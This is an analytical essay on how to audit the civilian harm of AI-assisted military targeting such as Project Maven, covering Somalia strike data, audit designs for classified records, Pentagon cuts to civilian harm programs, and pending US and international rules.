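To audit a campaign, researchers have to ask what would have happened without the software. The best public attempt is Shabibi's November 2026 analysis for Airwars, which compares US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven came into use at Baledogle air base in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the figures that Airwars and The Intercept published:

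| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | about 1.5 times |

Most of the rise in deaths came with the rise in strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, or 35 more than before. The other 19 additional deaths reflect the increase in deaths per strike.

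That second increase could be due to chance. The share of harmful strikes rose by roughly six percentage points, from about nine of 64 strikes to about 31 of 153. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about four points to a rise of about 17. Deaths per strike are even less certain, because a few very deadly strikes can change the average.

The rules also changed shortly before Maven arrived. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". This reportedly removed the requirement for near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, though the White House would not confirm it. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to rely more on contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number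 of strikes and the harm per strike.

A fairer analysis would start in March 2017 and compare the nine months under the new rules before Maven arrived with the period after. The first period would contain few strikes, and some of the other changes might still overlap with Maven's arrival. Gopal suggested a similar design for Mosul, where a December 2016 rule change let more officers call in strikes. He proposed comparing strikes in east Mosul just before and just after the change, since the battle for the more crowded west began weeks later. He said the difference within 15 days was "like night and day". A comparison for Somalia would also need to cover the same places over a short period.

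Changes in reporting could also produce part of the increase. The counts come mostly from local reports. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, while US forces have confirmed only five. Local reports may have been more complete in one period than in the other. If strikes harmed civilians 28% of the time throughout, and researchers learned of half of those cases in the first period and 70% in the second, the recorded rate would rise from 14% to about 20%, close to the rise Airwars found. Reporting could also have become less complete, in which case the real increase was larger than the recorded one.

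Nobody outside the military knows which of the 153 strikes used Maven. Early Maven was also very different from today's system. According to Bot Mutiny's account of Katrina Manson's book on the project, the first models were less than 30% accurate in difficult new terrain, and sometimes less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone video from there.

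The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), says that other factors contributed to the rise and that AI's role is nearly impossible to establish while the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The headline alone could easily suggest that Maven caused the rise. Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but gave no figures. The analysis is good evidence against any claim that harm visibly fell in Somalia after Maven arrived, but it doesn't show whether harm would have been higher or lower without Maven.

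Maven could also have raised the number of deaths without making any strike less accurate, because one of its purposes was to find more targets. If it made even half of the 89 additional strikes possible, then at the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, about 17 deaths would be partly due to Maven.

### What could show that AI lowers harm

CNA makes the main case that AI can protect civilians. Its researchers found 12 common routes to harm in more than 2,000 incidents and think AI could at least partly reduce the risk from each. Most of the incidents involved poor knowledge of nearby civilians, and alerts and image comparisons might improve that knowledge. The evidence from Somalia doesn't test this idea because developers built early Maven to find targets. A tool that finds more targets can increase harm even if one that warns of civilians would reduce it.

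A military could test the warning tool fairly by giving it to some strike units before others, in random order, and having auditors investigate random samples of strikes by units with and without it. The auditors shouldn't know which units had the tool. Militaries introduce new software in stages anyway, so the test need not delay the tool's introduction much. But auditors would need to investigate about 1,140 strikes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of harmful strikes from 4% to 2%.

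Auditors should also count the attacks that crews called off after a warning, and check whether civilians were present. Successful warnings leave no casualties, so casualty records alone would miss part of the tool's benefit. If 30 warnings stopped attacks and investigators confirm that civilians were present in 24 cases, the tool probably prevented some harm, though perhaps in fewer than 24 cases, because crews might have noticed some of the civilians without it.

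In Gaza, Israeli forces introduced AI alongside other changes that would increase civilian deaths. An Arab Reform Initiative essay notes that they found targets in a month that would previously have taken a year to find. They also raised the number of civilian casualties they would accept in a strike from 10 to 20, and allowed more than 100 in some cases. The same essay cites Israeli military data indicating that 83% of the people killed by May 2025 were civilians. These figures strongly contradict any claim that AI is enough to keep civilian deaths low. They can't show how many people would have died under the same rules without AI, because commanders could have raised the threshold whatever software they used.

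Iran has the opposite problem, because Maven supported nearly every US strike. Any strikes made without it were probably unusual, such as troops defending themselves, and would make a poor comparison. Earlier wars are also a poor comparison because their targets, weapons and pace were different. Airwars found that the first days of bombing in Iran hit far more sites than any recent US or Israeli campaign. Investigating a sample of the strikes could still show whether the forecasts were accurate. Updates to the software during the campaign might also allow comparisons between versions, if the strike records include the version used.

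### Auditing classified records

Most of the records that an audit needs are secret. That limits who can read them, but the military can still publish useful results. The audit could work like this:

1. Before each strike, the system seals the file and computes a short code from it. Changing even one digit of the file would change the code.
2. The military publishes the codes, or one combined code for each day if it wants to hide the number of strikes.
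3. After some months, a public lottery picks the sample, so neither the military nor the inspectors can choose convenient cases.
4. Inspectors with security clearances, who don't report to the command that carried out the strikes, check the files against the codes and investigate the outcomes.
5. They publish the totals and give the details to Congress in secret.

The published result could be a single sentence: "Of 10,000 strikes forecast to harm no one, we sampled 200, assessed 190 and found six that harmed civilians." This reveals no target, source or location. A more detailed breakdown belongs in the secret version because it might help an enemy, for example by revealing that one kind of camera misses people under trees.

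The United States already releases some totals without obvious damage, such as the Yemen deaths covered in Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). For Somalia, by contrast, the public learned from a document obtained under the Freedom of Information Act that US Africa Command had tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties in 2018 and judged two credible (The Intercept, 2019). From those two numbers, outsiders can work out that the command rejected or had not accepted 12 allegations, and can look into them.

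Outside groups can supply evidence that inspectors don't have. Costs of War published Mwatana's findings that 46 US strike incidents in Yemen killed 213 civilians between December 2023 and May 2025. A cleared inspector could look up all 46 in the military's files and, without revealing how the military had chosen the targets, publish how many matched a US strike, how many of those had a forecast of zero, and how many the military had assessed.

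Khan and Gopal's work in Iraq included a simple form of this exchange. They gave the Air Force the coordinates and dates of their 103 sites. Its analysts checked these against the secret log and marked each site as a "probable" or "unlikely" coalition strike. But the analysts belonged to the force under examination, and they found matches for only 30 sites. An independent inspector should do the matching. Outsiders can also test the log by including sites they already know the coalition struck, such as the water plant in its own video. If several of those are missing from the log, the inspector should not accept "no record of a strike" as a reason to close a case.

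The Air Force general in charge of the campaign, Jeffrey Harrigian, told the two journalists that finding the truth would take both their view from the ground and his from the air. The public now gets less of the military's view in Somalia. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025 and has since carried out a record number of strikes. Anyone repeating the Airwars comparison there with today's software can count the strikes but will have no official casualty figures to check against the local reports.

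## Rules and institutions that could require validation

A military has little incentive to look for errors in its own forecasts unless someone with authority makes it. In the United States, the Secretary of Defense can order validation and Congress can require it by law. Between 2018 and early 2025 they created much of what validation would need, including staff and software. In 2025 the Pentagon cut most of the staff and stopped the software, although the laws and orders that called for them remain in force.

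### What the American reforms built

In August 2022, Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin issued the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. It contains 11 objectives and 133 actions, all due by September 2025 (Department of Defense Inspector General, 2026). Of the actions, 99 were due within about 13 months. The plan drew on nine earlier studies, and congressional auditors found that it covered 61 of those studies' 68 recommendations.

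The Pentagon's 2023 instruction on civilian harm, DoDI 3000.17, turned much of the plan into standing policy. Two laws support it. A 2018 law makes a senior civilian official responsible for a policy on civilian casualties, which must include uniform standards for recording data. A 2022 law requires the Secretary of Defense to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. A new secretary can rewrite the instruction, but the requirements in these laws would remain unless Congress repealed them.

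| What the reforms created | What a validator could use it for | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data platform | Comparing harm assessments from every command | The Army stopped paying for it in 2025 |
| Civilian harm assessment cells | Finding out what happened after a strike | Most commands set one up, but few practiced using it |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | Common methods, training and analysis | Nine staff in September 2025 |
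| Red teams | A record of doubts about a target before the strike | The Army ended its training |
| DoDI 3000.17 | Authority to demand records and reviews | In force, but under review |

Validation depends most on the platform and the assessment cells. Without the cells there is little reliable data on outcomes, and if there is no platform, someone has to collect that data from each command in whatever form the command keeps it. Even a working platform would have held only reports of harm. The forecasts are in the strike files, so someone would still have had to match them to the reports.

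Red teams are less essential to validation, because they can prevent a bad strike without showing how accurate the estimates are. But their objections could be useful data. If a red team objected to 30 of 500 targets and the commander struck 20 of the 30 anyway, investigating those 20 and a random sample of the other strikes would show whether the red team tends to object to the bad targets. According to the Department of War, Central Command has used red-team and civilian environment analysts in real targeting, during Operation Poseidon Archer.

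The center was the only one of these bodies whose main job was to learn from the experience of every command. In fiscal year 2025 it finished a basic course that trained 212 people, ran a pilot course to certify staff for the assessment cells, and produced a classified study of lessons about civilian harm from the 2025 campaign in Yemen. It also found that military exercises almost everywhere lacked realistic civilians. This affects software testing too, because accurate estimates of civilian presence in an exercise without families give a commander very little evidence of how the software will perform in a city.

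### What the Pentagon cut

In February 2025 the acting head of Pentagon policy and the Secretary of the Army each proposed to shrink or close the center. The Army also proposed scrapping the action plan and the 2023 instruction. In May the department asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the center, and in its June budget request it proposed cutting money and positions for civilian harm work throughout the department.

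As of April 2026, Secretary Hegseth had not announced a decision on the proposals, but the program had shrunk anyway. An official at one command told the inspector general that the command had shed most of its civilian harm staff and duties by March 2025. Another said the command didn't want to spend resources on a program that might soon change. The committee of senior officials in charge of the plan has apparently not met since December 2024.

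The center's staff fell from about 40 people in January 2025 to nine (seven civilians and two service members) by the end of September. The Department of War describes this as a cut of about two-thirds, but by its own figures the cut was about 78%.

If one person needs two weeks to investigate a strike, investigating a random sample of 200 would take 400 weeks of work. Forty people could finish in ten weeks, but nine would need about 44 weeks and could do nothing else during that time.

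The Army stopped work on the data platform after three of five planned test releases. The platform was supposed to serve three of the nine purposes lawmakers gave the center. The center has since begun looking for a substitute among software the department already owns. Validation needs a table of forecasts and outcomes more than a purpose-built system, so existing software might be enough if every command fills in the table the same way.

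The Army's red-team school, which reopened in August 2023, also lost its funding. The Joint Staff and the center have been discussing replacement training with the University at Albany.

### The inspector general's findings and the Pentagon's answer

In the May 2026 report, the Department of Defense Inspector General found that the department had not fully completed any of the 11 objectives. In February 2025, seven were mostly complete and four were partly complete, although an appendix to the report gives the numbers as six and five. By July 2025, the evaluators considered all 11 at risk.

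Some of the problems began well before the cuts. Fourteen parts of the department told the evaluators they had struggled to hire qualified people. The senior committee took until December 2024 to settle which office was responsible for each action, and even then it listed only "combatant commands" for some of them. An official described the data in the tracking software as incomplete and inaccurate. The evaluators couldn't check this because the policy office denied them access to the software and wouldn't let them observe a meeting.

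The Department of War has explained the cuts only briefly in public, attributing them to a "Department-wide realignment of priorities and resources". In a December 2025 reply to the inspector general, Elbridge Colby, the Under Secretary for policy, wrote that the center and the policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities. He saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance with the two laws. He believed the department already complied because it had named the senior official and the center still had full-time staff. The Joint Staff also maintained that the department was meeting its legal duties.

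The inspector general disagreed. The 2018 law requires the official to oversee compliance with the policy, so naming someone isn't enough. The 2022 law gives the center specific tasks, and it may lack the people and software to do them. The report concludes that the department "may not comply" with its own policy, but doesn't find a violation. Its two recommendations, a compliance plan and standard training materials for the commands, were both unresolved when the report came out.

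Some of the sharpest criticism came from officials in the Joint Staff and the regional commands, who told the evaluators that the cuts would increase the risk of civilian casualties, failed strikes, damaged alliances and longer wars. They pointed out that striking the wrong target wastes munitions and takes staff away from their normal work to deal with the consequences. So there is a military case for the program even apart from protecting civilians.

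The best argument for the cuts, which the department hardly makes, is that the program was slow and badly run. Testers found its database unusable, so it could not have been used to validate anything on October 1, 2025. But that is a reason to fix the database or buy a simpler one, and the department has announced no replacement. Colby's reply doesn't explain how nine people will do the work planned for 40. A fuller explanation may still come, since the department expected to finish reviewing the center by the end of January 2026 and the policy by the end of the year.

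### What the bills in Congress would require

In May and June 2026, senators introduced six bills on military AI. Both chambers also put AI rules into their versions of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. Just Security compared the proposals in July. Four kinds of requirement matter most for validation, and no proposal has all of them. A dash in the table means the comparison mentions no such provision.

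| Proposal | Tests with realistic civilians | Errors no worse than trained operators' | Retained records | Incident repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff | Yes | — | — | Yes |
| Slotkin | — | Only as a condition for a waiver | — | — |
| Gillibrand | Tests, but civilians not specified | — | Documentation and audits for high-consequence uses | — |
| Kelly | — | — | Records of targeting decisions | — |
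| Coons and Reed | Tests, but civilians not specified | — | — | — |
| Senate defense bill | Realistic conditions, and reviews of risk to "nontargets" | — | — | Yes |
| House defense bill | Pentagon must write testing rules | — | Pentagon must write rules on auditability | Reporting program for incidents |

The sixth bill, from Senators Kelly and Tom Cotton, would have the Pentagon study when AI improves or weakens the performance of the people who use it. The study could produce data on how often reviewers catch errors.

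Senator Adam Schiff's bill has the strongest testing rule. It would require tests in operational conditions with a realistic civilian presence, whichever route the Pentagon uses to buy the system. Covering every route would stop the services from using faster ones to avoid testing, which congressional auditors had warned about. The Senate defense bill calls for realistic conditions but doesn't specify civilians, so a test with no civilians present could satisfy it.

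**Error rates.** Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would ban autonomous weapons that use lethal force without appropriate human judgment. The Secretary could waive the ban in extraordinary circumstances if, among other conditions, the system's error rate was no higher than that of human operators. This error test applies only to waivers. The Senate defense bill keeps the ban but drops the waiver, including the error test. This makes the ban stronger but leaves no numerical standard for any AI system, including software that estimates civilian presence.

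A standard of this kind would also need a separate limit on missed civilians, as any test of the software does. Suppose testers show analysts and the software 1,000 scenes, 100 of them with civilians. The analysts miss civilians in 10 scenes and raise 45 false alarms, for 55 errors. The software misses civilians in 20 scenes and raises 9 false alarms, for 29 errors. The software would pass with about half the analysts' error rate, despite missing civilians in twice as many scenes.

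**Records.** Senator Mark Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would require documentation and audits for high-consequence uses of AI. Just Security notes that the bills give little guidance on what a record must contain. A file with only the final estimate and the approval might satisfy the bills, but an auditor also needs the software's original output.

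**Repositories.** The Senate defense bill would set up a repository of AI failures, and Schiff's bill has a similar one. Their contents would depend on what counts as a failure. At Minab, software may have ranked a site as designed, using a label that was ten years out of date, and an engineer could reasonably report that nothing malfunctioned. If software wrongly marks a house as empty and nobody investigates the strike, nobody will know there was a failure to record. The military would also have to log every use of the software to calculate an error rate, since thirty incidents would be a 3% rate in 1,000 uses but 0.03% in 100,000.

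According to Just Security, none of the Senate bills systematically requires a civilian harm assessment specific to AI, either before the military starts using a system or after a strike the system contributed to. Kelly's bill would write a civilian harm office into law but give it no specific duties on AI. The bills also don't limit the pace of strikes, although the number of errors grows with the number of targets.

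The Senate proposals are also too narrow. They deal mainly with autonomous weapons and the final decision to use force, so they might not cover a tool that sorts satellite images or estimates how many people live in a building. Representative Sara Jacobs's provision in the House bill looks more useful in this respect. It would have the Pentagon extend its policy on autonomous weapons to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, which would seem to include AI that estimates casualties. But the Pentagon would write the testing and auditing rules itself, and they could be weak.

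A short rule could require the Pentagon to store each forecast before the strike, have people outside the command investigate a random sample of outcomes, and report to Congress every year on how the forecasts compared with those outcomes. The published comparison of the bills lists no equivalent requirement.

### Where the defense bill stands

The final text of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act was still not public on December 3, 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the AI provisions in its version by the summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Senate Democrats then blocked the bill over the war in Iran, and the House passed its own version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). In October, *Important Asia Provisions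 in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's because the full Senate still had not passed one.

On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step toward combining the defense bill with a stopgap spending measure. Government funding runs out on December 11. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, report that Thune thought the defense bill was far enough along to pass and expected its text soon. The remaining disputes were about money and whether to block offensive operations against Iran. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists only versions of the House bill, so it doesn't show which AI provisions the negotiators have kept.

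If Congress doesn't pass these bills before the new Congress meets on January 3, they lapse and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. The bills might do better then, since Democrats will control the House and nearly all the sponsors of the Senate bills are Democrats.

### Other countries and international statements

Other governments have promised to test military AI or to investigate civilian harm. No public rule in the examples below clearly requires anyone to compare forecasts with outcomes across a set of strikes.

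**The Netherlands** came under the most pressure to change, because of the Hawija strike. In 2022 the defense minister, Kajsa Ollongren, announced measures on reducing and reporting civilian harm, which the ministry had discussed with researchers and aid groups. The measures should produce better information about outcomes, but they apparently don't require scoring the estimates. A small ally also often works from another country's intelligence, and however good its reporting is, it can validate an estimate only if that country shares the inputs. It also needs to keep its own records. In March 2025 the Dutch ministry found video of the Hawija strike that it had believed was gone, nearly ten years after the bombing and weeks after the official inquiry had reported.

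**Britain's** 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, calls for testing and assurance throughout a system's life. It covers how the software performs but sets no rule about casualty forecasts. British outcome data would be of little use for validation because the ministry has acknowledged one civilian death from its years of air strikes on the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. A program that always predicted zero deaths would appear almost perfectly accurate against that record.

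**NATO** adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. The reliability principle calls for testing and assurance within clearly defined uses throughout a system's life. In 2025 the alliance bought its own version of Maven, so the principle now applies to the kind of software discussed here. The principle doesn't mention comparing estimates with actual casualties. NATO's force in Afghanistan did set up a cell to record civilian casualties in 2008, but the cell was part of that one mission, and member states generally investigate their own strikes.

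**Israel** has a legal duty that comes closer. In a 2006 judgment on targeted killings, its Supreme Court held that after an attack on a civilian suspected of taking part in hostilities, an independent investigation must examine the circumstances of the attack and how precisely the military identified the target. This checks outcomes, including misidentification, but only case by case. The military's fact-finding body, set up in 2014, likewise examines exceptional incidents. Neither produces an error rate unless someone also examines ordinary strikes. The military says its methods of assessing harm are highly accurate, so it presumably has some data that could support the claim.

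**International statements** are voluntary. More than 50 countries have endorsed the 2023 US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which calls for rigorous testing within a system's defined uses. A military could comply through laboratory testing alone, without visiting any strike sites.

The 2022 Dublin declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas is the closest thing to an international commitment on outcomes, though it isn't about AI. Governments that endorsed it promised that their forces would assess damage "to the degree feasible" and learn from it. They also promised to collect and publish data on harm to civilians where feasible and appropriate. The United States, Britain and the Netherlands endorsed the declaration, and Israel did not. The qualifications let governments decide how much to do, and the Pentagon's cuts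 show how little the promise restrains a government that changes its priorities. But any government that has saved its forecasts could compare them with data collected under the declaration.
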